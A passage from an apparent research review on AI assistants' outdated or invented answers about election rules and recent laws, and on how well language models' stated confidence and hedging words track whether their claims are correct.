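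For Pennsylvania, each of the six models wrote in at least one language that a missing or wrong date on the outer envelope could by itself invalidate a mail ballot, but a court had ruled in 2025 that it could not. For Minnesota, models often wrote that the witness for an absentee ballot must be a registered voter or a notary, although the state has accepted any adult citizen since 2024.

GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89 per cent of the ordinary questions in English, Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84 per cent, and the other four models to between 61 and 66 per cent. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave outdated information in 20 per cent of its English answers, compared with about 3 per cent across the other five models. It produced about 30 of the roughly 54 outdated answers. DeepSeek also described the current election cycle as 2025 in 36 replies, even though it had web search. Van Adrichem and colleagues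 similarly found that a model's verb tenses can imply an earlier year than the one it states.

Models were also more accurate about a rule when asked about it directly. Utah asks mail voters for a four-digit identification number, but a ballot without the number can still count if the signature matches. When the researchers asked specifically about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. They also asked three broader questions about voting by mail, which are more like requests for a summary. Of the 36 answers, nine mentioned the number and only four explained that the signature could replace it.

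De la Fuente and colleagues criticise the models for false certainty. The models often gave definite answers about rules that were conditional or had recently changed, without warning the reader.

These error rates probably overstate the problem nationally, because the researchers chose states with recent changes, lawsuits and disputes. They asked each question only once, and they reached five of the models through developers' interfaces, which can behave differently from the apps that voters use. The services have also changed since June. OpenAI announced on 20 October that ChatGPT now includes voting information from Democracy Works, which compiles it with state and local election officials (*Election information and safeguards in 2026*, 2026).

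Other tests found fewer outright errors. States United's *AI and Elections* examined ChatGPT and Google's AI answers. CyberScoop reported that the error rates of both fell to zero in the 2026 follow-up tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan. Yet ChatGPT's lists of primary candidates for governor were incomplete 88.9 per cent of the time. An answer can contain no false statements and still leave out what the voter needed, so the difference between counting errors and counting complete answers partly explains why the two studies look so different.

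### Outdated or invented

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue classed about 6 per cent of English answers as "inaccurate" and about the same share as outdated. These figures don't show that models invent rules as often as they repeat old ones, because the "inaccurate" category includes both invented requirements or deadlines and answers that present a conditional outcome as automatic. Many of the errors about Ohio were of the second kind, with models oversimplifying what happens when someone votes at the wrong polling place. Invented rules must therefore account for less than 6 per cent of answers, though the report gives no separate figure.

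A test from July 2026 points more strongly towards outdated information. Search Engine World's *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones* put 50 questions to 15 assistants in German and English. The correct answers to 44 of the questions had recently changed, and the assistants gave 242 outdated or wrong answers to these, or about 18 per cent. Google's AI Mode, for example, stated that Germany's reduced VAT rate for restaurant meals had expired at the end of 2023, although the rate had returned on 1 January 2026. The other six questions were controls about facts that had not changed, and none of the 195 answers to them reported a false change. One control was a trap about a widely discussed increase in the German broadcasting fee that never became law.

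Search Engine World is a marketing site, and its article advises companies on how to influence AI answers. The data also don't fully support the headline, because the 242 answers include some that were never true, such as a German tax allowance from Perplexity that matched neither the 2025 nor the 2026 figure. Six controls are also very few. Even if 39 per cent of all unchanged facts could lead at least one assistant to invent a change, a random set of six would include none of those facts about one time in twenty. The 195 control answers are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they repeat the same six questions.

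The controls also tested for only one kind of invention, a change that never happened. They could not detect plausible invented details, such as a made-up effective date for a real law. Such details are more likely where documents are scarce, but all six controls concerned well-known facts.

Some errors are clearly inventions. In early 2024, Meta's Llama 2 produced the false claim that Californians could vote by text message, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. No American state has ever allowed this, so the model could not have been repeating an outdated rule. A more recent error is harder to classify. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, describes a Washington Post review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides, in which ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that was not taking place. This looks like an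 invention, but Missouri did elect a senator in 2024, so the model may have been repeating an old race.

When assistants make errors about prominent rules that have changed, the evidence suggests that their answers are more often outdated or oversimplified than invented, especially when they can search the web. This is much less certain for obscure details. The Post's reviewers found that chatbots failed to identify the congressional district for an exact address 48 per cent of the time, and a wrong district number could be outdated, guessed or copied from an unreliable website.

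An invented rule has no genuine source, so searching for one should at least raise doubts, but an outdated rule appears in many genuine sources. A tenant who is told that an objection needs a handwritten signature, and who checks this in a 2023 commentary on section 574b, will find the same rule there. To catch the mistake, the tenant has to compare the date of the commentary with the date of the last amendment.

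## How well models tell knowledge from guesses

An assistant could have helped the tenant by warning that its memory of section 574b might be out of date. To place such warnings well, it needs a signal that is stronger for claims it gets right than for those it gets wrong. Researchers usually get this signal by asking the model how confident it is, or by reading the probabilities it assigned to its own words. They judge the signal by two standards, and a model can meet one while failing the other.

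### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the share of claims that prove correct. Of 50 claims made at 90 per cent confidence, about 45 should be right. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort the claims into groups by confidence, often ten of them, and compare each group's average confidence with the share that is correct:

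$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of claims, $n_b$ the number in group $b$, $\text{conf}(b)$ their average confidence and $\text{acc}(b)$ the share correct. Suppose a model makes 50 claims at 90 per cent confidence and gets 40 right, then makes 50 at 60 per cent confidence and gets 30 right. The first group is off by ten points and the second by none, so the ECE is 0.05.

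*Discrimination* is the ability of a confidence signal to separate correct claims from incorrect ones. Its usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve shows, for every possible confidence threshold, what share of the correct claims and what share of the incorrect ones lie above it. The area under it has a simpler reading. Pick one correct and one incorrect claim at random, and the AUROC is the chance that the correct one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

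$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

A perfect signal has an AUROC of 1, and a coin toss has an AUROC of 0.5. For example, a summary might contain three correct claims, with confidence of 95, 80 and 60 per cent, and two incorrect ones, with confidence of 70 and 60 per cent. Matching each correct claim with each incorrect one gives six pairs. The correct claim has higher confidence in four pairs, lower in one and equal in one. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 4.5 ÷ 6, or 0.75.

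Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, describe a model that gives 60 per cent confidence to every answer and is right 60 per cent of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, but its AUROC is only 0.5 because it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence. Someone who reads 100 claims from this model can expect about 40 to be wrong but can't tell which from the confidence scores.

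Now suppose another model gives 95 per cent to its 60 correct claims and 75 per cent to its 40 incorrect ones. Its ECE is a very poor 0.33, but its AUROC is 1, so anyone who noticed the pattern could sort its claims without a mistake. Rescaling the numbers would fix its calibration, but no rescaling would help the first model, whose numbers contain no information about which claims are correct. Real models can also score very differently on the two measures. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.811 and an ECE of 0.331 for a Microsoft model on rheumatology questions.

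### What models claim to know about dated facts

*FinDendro*, the benchmark in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, compares what models can answer about dated facts with what they claim to know. It was built for finance, where researchers who test a model's forecasts on past markets must be sure it doesn't already know the outcomes. Some of them rely on the model's stated knowledge cutoff.

The benchmark has 2,226 facts about the US economy and financial markets from 1999 to 2026. Of these, 1,353 are monthly economic figures such as inflation, 540 are month-end share prices, and 333 are Federal Reserve interest-rate outcomes. Each fact first appears as a multiple-choice question. For inflation in June 2023, the options were 2.8, 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4 per cent. In a second version, each value appears twice, once labelled "I know this value" and once labelled "I do not know this value" and offered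 as a best guess. A model can therefore select "I do not know this value" and still pick the right number.

Some of these questions are easy to guess. The option closest to the previous month's figure was correct for 47 per cent of the numerical facts, so the researchers left those facts out when they scored knowledge. The Federal Reserve left rates unchanged in 78 per cent of months, so a model could score well by always choosing "unchanged". To prevent this, the researchers scored rises, cuts and unchanged months separately and averaged the three results. After these controls, 1,340 facts remain, and random guessing would score about 27 per cent.

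| Model | Answered correctly | Claimed to know | Correct when it claimed to know | Correct when it disclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

GPT-5 knew much more than it claimed to know, while the two small Qwen models claimed to know about 70 per cent of the facts and did little better than chance. The first two columns cover slightly different sets of facts, because the claims are counted over all 2,226. On the 1,340 controlled facts, the published breakdown implies that GPT-5 claimed to know about 45 per cent, so the gap between what it knew and what it claimed is smaller but still large.

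GPT-5 seems to have been much better at identifying dates beyond its training than at identifying which earlier facts it had retained. Its measured knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024, and it disclaimed all 231 controlled facts from after that quarter. It also disclaimed 46 per cent of the facts from before that point, but got 75 per cent of those disclaimed facts right. The 61 per cent in the table combines the two periods.

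The dates of the facts also make the last two columns look better than they should. GPT-5 was right 34 points more often on facts it said it knew than on facts it said it didn't know, but when the researchers compared facts from the same period, the difference shrank to 18 points. For GPT-4o it was 39 points. GPT-4o knew less than GPT-5, but its claims better separated what it knew from what it didn't.

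Llama-3.3-70B made the more dangerous mistake. Its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, but it kept claiming knowledge until early 2023, seven quarters later. The researchers measured this gap from the point where accuracy had fallen halfway from its 2015–2020 level to chance, to the point where the claim rate had halved. With looser thresholds, Llama's gap was still six or seven quarters, but GPT-4o's grew from one quarter to six.

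How closely claims matched accuracy also depended on the kind of fact. GPT-5 picked the right share price 59 per cent of the time but claimed to know it only 5 per cent of the time. The match was closest on Federal Reserve decisions, where the four larger models ranged from claiming knowledge 4 percentage points less often than they were right to 16 points more often. This is encouraging for policy summaries, but it compares two averages, as calibration does. A model that got 80 per cent of the decisions right and claimed to know 80 per cent would show no gap even if it had assigned its claims at random. Rate decisions are also among the most heavily reported policy events in the world, and models are likely to remember much less about an agency notice.

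Adding an instruction to the prompt sharply reduced how often GPT-5 claimed to know an outcome but barely changed its accuracy. When the researchers asked for predictions, GPT-5 claimed to know the outcome already in 39 per cent of cases. When they also told it to assume that the date was the end of the month before and to answer accordingly, that figure fell to 1 per cent, while accuracy went from 76 to 75 per cent. GPT-5 was partly just following the instruction, but a developer still can't treat "I do not know" as a reliable measure of what the model remembers when the prompt encourages that answer.

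### Two ways for a label to be wrong

*Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) has names for the two errors. An *illusion* is a claim to know something that the model gets wrong, and an *omission* is a denial of something that it gets right:

$$\text{illusion rate} = P(\text{claims to know} \mid \text{wrong}), \qquad \text{omission rate} = P(\text{disclaims} \mid \text{right})$$

These formulas, applied to FinDendro's published percentages, give GPT-5 an illusion rate of roughly 10 per cent and an omission rate of roughly 45 per cent. For Llama-3.3-70B, the rates are about 39 and 32 per cent.

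Illusions mix guesses in with documented claims, so readers have no reason to check the guesses. Omissions add needless warnings, which don't mislead readers about the law but do make warnings less useful. Most of the facts that GPT-5 disclaimed were correct. If an assistant flagged its claims about a new law that way, a reader who deleted every flagged sentence would lose more correct information than incorrect, and a reader who checked a few and found them correct would soon ignore the flags.

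The multiple-choice format probably inflates these omission rates. GPT-5 said it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then picked the correct 55.51 from four options. It may have found that number the most familiar of the four without being able to produce it unaided, in which case "I do not know this value" was a fair description. Lucky guesses also count as omissions. If GPT-5 either knew a fact or guessed blindly, a score of 61 per cent on facts it said it did not know, with chance at 27, would mean that it knew slightly under half of them.

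An assistant writing a summary can also leave out a date, give only the year, or add "probably". FinDendro allows none of these options, so it can't measure how often a model would include an uncertain fact or warn about it without being asked. Forcing a choice between knowing and not knowing also hides any intermediate levels of confidence.

### What it costs to leave out the guesses

Yona and colleagues argue that a model's confidence doesn't cleanly separate right claims from wrong ones, so an assistant that drops every claim below some confidence threshold would lose some correct claims too. In their account, models have become more accurate on factual questions mainly by storing more facts, and have improved much less at recognising what they don't know. They conjecture that recognising this is inherently hard and that models may be unable to do it fully.

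Published AUROC values cluster between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) found similar values, from 0.76 to 0.85, using the word probabilities of four small open models on trivia questions.

To show what such values mean, Yona and colleagues took a model that is wrong on 25 per cent of questions and asked how many correct answers it would have to withhold to reduce its error rate to 5 per cent. The first row below is the starting point, and the counts in the other rows follow from their percentages.

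| AUROC | Correct answers withheld | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, with no abstention | 0% | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| 0.71 | 52% | 36 | 5 | 59 |
| 0.85 | About 28% | 54 | 5 | 41 |
| 0.95 or more | Under 5% | Over 71 | 5 | Under 24 |

For a summary with 20 claims, five of them wrong, an AUROC of 0.71 would mean cutting about eight of the 15 correct claims to get down to one error. Even that overstates the benefit, because the 5 per cent error rate is a share of all questions, including those the model no longer answers. Out of 100 questions, the model still answers 41 and gets five wrong, so 12 per cent of its answers are wrong.

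No real model produced these figures for correct answers lost. For the case at 0.71, Yona and colleagues generated 25,000 artificial answers. They drew the confidence scores for right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, chosen to resemble a published chart of real models. They then adjusted the scores until calibration was almost perfect, so that poor discrimination alone would account for the loss. The AUROC range comes from real measurements, but mostly on older models such as GPT-4. The loss also depends on where the two distributions overlap, so two signals with the same AUROC can lead to different losses. Yona and colleagues therefore advise researchers to publish the whole curve of errors against correct answers lost.

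In the rheumatology study, GPT-6 Luna, a current model, made only a handful of errors on a set of examination questions. A confidence threshold of 90 per cent would have held back 37 of its answers in Spanish, only three of which were wrong.

Researchers disagree about whether the limit is fundamental. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) used the internal activations of models with eight billion parameters to try to separate questions the models could answer from those they couldn't. The two sets separated cleanly far from the dividing line but overlapped near it. The overlap fits the conjecture that the limit is fundamental, but some of it comes from how the questions were sorted, since a lucky guess puts an unknown fact in the "known" pile. Other researchers think that models do represent truth internally and that better tools will extract it. Yona and colleagues doubt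 that this holds for obscure facts. They would rather have models keep uncertain answers and word them with matching doubt, which they call faithful uncertainty.

### Evidence that models discriminate better than this

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) is an early source of optimism that models can tell knowledge from guesses. The researchers, at Anthropic, tested models of up to 52 billion parameters, mostly before any post-training. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. When the researchers asked a model whether its own answers were true, the ones it judged true were correct far more often than its answers overall.

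They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. For each trivia question, they drew 30 answers from a model and used the share that were correct as the training target. On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions reached an AUROC of 0.864. The skill carried over unevenly to other tasks. When a model was trained only on trivia, its predictions scored 0.928 on arithmetic, 0.687 on writing short programs and 0.606 on completing story passages. Training on those tasks as well raised the score for story passages to 0.853.

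When the researchers put a relevant source in the prompt, the model's predicted chance of knowing the answer went up. An assistant that looks things up could use a signal like that to help separate documented claims from undocumented ones.

In several studies from 2026, newer models scored above 0.85, which Yona and colleagues took as the top of the range. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models to state their confidence along with each trivia answer. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) and *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) cover medicine. In the widest survey, *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) asked each of 33 models for answers and confidence on up to 1,500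 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects.

| Model | Questions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 99 trivia questions | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99 trivia questions | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 | 108 medical cases | 0.92 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 1,271 medical questions | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | MMLU | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | MMLU | 0.65 |
| GPT-5-nano | 108 medical cases | 0.64 |

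The most persuasive high score is for GPT-6 Luna Decisions, a model that returns a probability with the option it selects. It assigned a probability of at least 90 per cent to 979 of its 1,271 answers, and 26 of those 979 were wrong. An assistant that gave only those 979 answers would cover 77 per cent of the questions, with an error rate of 2.7 per cent. That is much better than any result in the simulation, although the simulated model probably started with more errors.

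DeepSeek Flash made only nine errors on the trivia questions and Claude Sonnet 5 made eight, so one confident mistake more or less would noticeably change their scores. GPT-5.5 made no errors on the medical cases, so its AUROC there could not be calculated. The models' confidence was also somewhat unstable. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request for confidence without changing its meaning or the answer, confidence crossed an 80 per cent threshold for between 4 and 9 per cent of answers.

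Cacioli's atlas offers evidence on whether models are getting better at recognising their own errors or just making fewer. Between Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, the AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.80. On questions that Opus 4.1 had confidently got wrong and Opus 4.5 still got wrong, average confidence fell from 89 to 81 per cent. Cacioli reads this as a real gain in self-monitoring, rather than growth in stored knowledge alone. But confidence fell just as much on those that Opus 4.5 corrected. The model had apparently become more cautious about hard questions in general, but no better at telling which of them it had got right. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 showed no further gain. Google's Gemma models also improved, mostly by correcting their old errors, and the newest remained about as confident when wrong.

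How a model is asked for its confidence matters as much as which model is asked. Twenty of the 33 models had also taken a test in which they chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer, and their results on it were unrelated to how well their numerical confidence worked on MMLU. So FinDendro's either-or claims can't show how well GPT-5 would do if asked for a percentage. Percentages can also be unreliable. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90 to 100 per cent, with an average of about 98, but about 83 per cent of them were right.

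### When the model has no right answer to find

Trivia and medical exam questions have settled answers that appear many times in training data, but the answer to a question about last month's ruling may not be in the model at all. Kadavath and colleagues found a similar problem in 2022 when they replaced one option in each multiple-choice question with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration both got worse, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely.

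The weakness persists in a recent legal test, *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), which asks models to pick the correct holding, a statement of what a court decided, from a list that sometimes doesn't contain it. In a pilot with 1,000 items, GPT-6 Luna picked a holding in 60 per cent of the cases where none was correct, and its stated confidence in those picks averaged 91 per cent. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.29. Abstaining below 90 per cent confidence removed many of the wrong picks, but finding that threshold required questions with known answers, which don't yet exist for a law passed last week.

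Evidence on recent events is thin. Meyer and colleagues left out claims whose truth changes over time, and so did the developers of one recent model when they trained it to abstain (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) is an exception. It gave 14 models 3,000 questions whose answers they should not have known, a quarter of them about events after the models' cutoffs. Models that were good at holding back did not reliably have well-calibrated confidence when they did answer, though 14 models are too few to rule out a connection. A low rate of guessing about recent events is therefore poor evidence that a model's confidence in its remaining answers is justified.

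A model's confidence ratings are useful only if something acts on them. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) had nine models rate their chances of success before and after attempting reasoning problems. Higher ratings went with more correct answers, but the models did not consistently put more work into the problems they rated low. The researchers then wrote a separate program that used Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings to determine when the model should try again. Accuracy rose from 48.3 to 56.9 per cent. Part of the gain came from the extra attempts, since combining four attempts at every problem reached 53.7 per cent, but the program did better with an average of 2.4 attempts.

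## What hedging words convey

Readers of a summary can't see the model's confidence ratings, so the wording has to show any doubt. The table applies three common ways to do this to the July sentence about the invented allergen rule.

| Device | Example | What the reader learns | What the reader still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | "The rule probably took effect in July." | The assistant is not sure of this claim | Where the claim comes from |
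| Evidential marker | "The agency says the rule took effect in July." | Where to check the claim | How sure the assistant is |
| Blanket notice | "My information may be out of date. The rule took effect in July." | Something in the answer may be wrong | Which part |

The evidential marker would be false here because the assistant worked out the July date from the usual interval and has no agency statement to refer to. The hedge "probably" would be honest but incomplete. It could mean that the assistant guessed the date or that it read the date on an unreliable website, and a reader would check those in different ways.

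A blanket notice applies equally to the March date, which has a source, and the July date, which has none. If five of a summary's 20 claims are wrong, a reader who takes the notice seriously has to check all 20 to find them. The notice can still help someone who doesn't know that a model's information stops at some date.

A hedge in every sentence has the same weakness, as Yona and colleagues point out.

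### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Some researchers argue for *faithful uncertainty*, wording whose firmness matches the model's confidence in each claim. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) proposed a way to measure it that penalizes both too much and too little hedging. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) adapted the method and applied it to 16 models.

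They begin with one answer from the model and split it into separate claims. Then they put the same question to the model 20 more times. A second model compares each claim with each new answer, and gives a score $x$ of 0 if the new answer supports the claim, 1 if it does not, and 0.5 if the comparison is unclear. The model's confidence in claim $A$ is

$$\text{conf}(A) = 1 - \frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20} x_k$$

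Confidence in this sense is a matter of consistency. A model is confident in a claim if it would make the same claim again.

The second model also rates how firmly the original answer words each claim. This rating, $\text{dec}(A)$, runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how probable a reader would think the claim from the wording alone. The last step compares the two numbers claim by claim. For an answer with $n$ claims,

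$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\text{dec}(A_i) - \text{conf}(A_i)\bigr|$$

Suppose 19 of the 20 new answers about the allergen rule agree that the agency published it in March, but only nine agree that it took effect in July. The model's confidence is then 0.95 in the March date and 0.45 in the July date. If a plain statement has a firmness of 1 and "probably" has a firmness of 0.7, the scores are as follows.

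| Wording | Firmness, March | Firmness, July | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dates stated plainly | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| "Probably" on both dates | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| "Probably" on the July date only | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.85 |

The selective hedge scores best, as it should. But hedging both dates also scores better than plain wording, even though it doesn't help the reader tell which date is uncertain.

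Averaging over many answers also lets a model that is nearly always confident score well by never hedging. Researchers therefore report *conditional mean faithful generation* (cMFG). They sort answers into bands, usually ten, by the model's confidence and give each band equal weight. A model that never hedges will score close to 1 in the most confident band and close to 0 in the least confident one, for an average of about 0.5 across all bands.

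Yona and colleagues report that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, and they describe 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is independent of its confidence. That is true of a model that never hedges. But by the same formula, a model that worded every claim as 80 per cent likely would score 0.66, and one that worded every claim as 50 per cent likely would score 0.75. A score within the reported range therefore does not prove that a model hedges the right claims.

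*MetaFaith* gives some reason to doubt that models' wording reflects their confidence. Without any instruction about uncertainty, the 16 models' average scores for matching the two were between 0.36 and 0.54 over ten sets of questions, and the models often worded answers almost as firmly as possible even when they were very unsure. With the best prompt for each set, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. Yet for 14 of the models, the average firmness of the wording was not statistically significantly correlated with average confidence across the sets and prompts. Some of the improvement may have come from hedging more in general.

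Longer prompts that told a model to reflect on its own confidence improved faithfulness by up to 61 per cent. Developers can also train models to hedge faithfully. The models in *MetaFaith*, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old. The firmness ratings are also approximate, since their correlation with human ratings was about 0.67.

Faithful wording matches the model's beliefs, which may be wrong. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday in three attempts, so comparing repeated answers would detect its uncertainty and call for a hedge. A model that has missed the amendment to section 574b might give the old handwriting rule 20 times out of 20. Its confidence would then be 1, and stating that rule without a hedge would be scored as fully faithful. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and expect only better knowledge to reduce them. Faithful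 hedging should therefore flag plausible inventions more often than outdated information, which seems to be the more common error for prominent rules that have changed.

### Whether models use hedges consistently

A model could use hedges unusually and still be informative. If the claims it marked with "perhaps" were consistently right 90 per cent of the time, regular users could learn to read the word that way.

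Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested seven models, including GPT-4o, on seven sets of questions. They calculated how often a model's answers were right when it used a particular hedge or statement of confidence, such as "fairly certain", and used these percentages to predict accuracy on other questions. The average calibration error was about 8 percentage points within the same set. Across different sets it was about 18, slightly worse than the 17 for percentages that the models stated when asked.

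How often answers with a given phrase were correct depended mostly on the difficulty of the questions, so "fairly certain" answers were more likely to be right on an easy set than on a hard one. The order of the phrases also changed between sets. The correlation between a model's rankings of them on two different sets averaged 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order.

*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, May 2026) reports a similar test of 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. Liu and Cohan compared each phrase with the model's confidence, measured by repeated answers, rather than with its accuracy. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 within a set and 0.26 across sets.

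The confidence behind the phrases also varied little. For GPT-5, the standard deviation was about 16 per cent of the mean. If the mean were 75 per cent, most phrases would reflect a confidence between 63 and 87 per cent, which leaves little room to distinguish "possibly" from "very likely".

The ranking of phrases looked much steadier than in the 2025 study, with a correlation of at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. But Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of a hedge as a marker. When they removed unhedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it stayed the same for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. So for most models, the presence of a hedge is much more informative than the choice of hedge. A prompt like those in *MetaFaith* made the phrases even harder to tell apart in all four models Liu and Cohan tried it on.

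Both studies used brief English answers to test questions, and Liu and Cohan discarded sentences with more than one hedge. Policy summaries are longer and often qualify a claim in several ways at once. To measure how often a model is right when it says "probably" about recent laws, someone would need many questions about recent laws with known answers, and results from trivia questions would be a poor substitute.

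Hedges still contain some information about which answers are right. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on human ratings to convert hedged answers into numbers. They measured how well those numbers separated right answers from wrong ones on three sets of factual questions. The table gives the AUROC for two OpenAI models.

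| Model and question set | Hedges, no instruction | Hedges, told to hedge when unsure | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, SimpleQA | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 mini, NQ-Open | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 mini, PopQA | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, SimpleQA | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, NQ-Open | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, PopQA | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

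Asking for hedges helped every time, but asking for percentages worked at least as well, and usually better. The figures for hedges include refusals, which Tao and colleagues counted as zero confidence. GPT-5 mini's high score on SimpleQA, a set of very hard questions, may be due more to its refusals than to words like "probably".

### Hesitant phrases with no particular doubt

Some cautious language isn't about any specific claim. If a summary ends by saying that the regulatory landscape is complex and important questions remain open, the statement doesn't help the reader judge whether the July date it gives is right.

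In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) uses the term "performed hesitancy" for language such as stock remarks about a subject's complexity and general statements about the limits of knowledge. He contrasts it with "genuine markers" such as "may" or "some studies suggest", which tie a claim to evidence or to a degree of possibility.

Bakhshi compared 225 argumentative essays: 75 by human experts, 75 by other human writers, and 75 by four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The human essays all predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

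| Markers per 100 sentences | Experts | Other writers | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performed hesitancy | 5.7 | 5.8 | 11.4 |
| Genuine markers | 28.3 | 18.2 | 24.2 |

Performed hesitancy appeared about twice as often in the models' essays as in those by experts or non-experts. The models also used genuine markers of hesitancy more often than non-experts did. They left the question open at the end of 24 per cent of their essays, compared with 3 per cent for experts and 8 per cent for non-experts.

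The prompt could account for part of the difference. Bakhshi told the models to acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty, but the human authors received no such instructions. He thinks the prompt reduced performed hesitancy and that ordinary model text would contain even more of it. But the prompt could just as easily have increased the hesitancy, since a model told to discuss uncertainty may add a few stock phrases about it.

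A language model did the labelling, and Bakhshi did not formally check its labels against those of human coders. The labels also classify only phrases, so "The rule may have taken effect in July" would count as genuine even if the model that wrote it used "may" out of habit. Opinion essays invite more reflection than summaries of new laws, so the rates could be quite different in the summaries.

### What readers take from a hedge

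Even a well-placed hedge works only if readers interpret it roughly as intended. In a 2024 paper named after the phrase "I'm not sure, but...", Kim and colleagues studied how hedging affects reliance and trust. Tao and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that people rely more on an AI system when it appears more confident, and that reliable expressions of uncertainty can make people's work with it more accurate.

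Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well a model's explanations convey its confidence to readers. They showed 301 people in the United States answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was correct. When readers saw the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates separated correct from incorrect answers only a little better than chance (AUROC 0.59 to 0.60). The models' internal probabilities for the same answers reached 0.75 to 0.78, so the explanations left out most of the models' information about which answers were likely to be wrong.

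In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths. Readers trusted answers more when the wording was more confident, as expected, and also when the explanation was longer. The extra text didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". A policy summary that adds background to a guessed date might therefore make the guess more convincing without making it easier to assess.

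Steyvers and colleagues then selected the ratings in which the hedge happened to match the model's internal confidence. Readers' estimates in this subset were better calibrated, and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, than their estimates with the ordinary explanations. This was a simulation based on existing ratings, so it doesn't show how people would respond to an assistant that always hedged this way.

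The readers did not get better at answering the multiple-choice questions themselves. Most had no expertise in the subjects, and when they overruled the model, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39 per cent of the time. A hedge can show someone where to be careful, but they still need a source to find the right date.

### How likely is "likely"?

People also disagree about how much doubt a given word expresses. Some earlier methods assigned "likely" a single value, such as 0.7. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) argue that readers understand such words as ranges. They had GPT-5 mini write answers in seven languages with varying degrees of confidence, and chose 80 per language. Seven to ten native speakers of each language then gave the lowest and highest confidence they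 thought each answer expressed.

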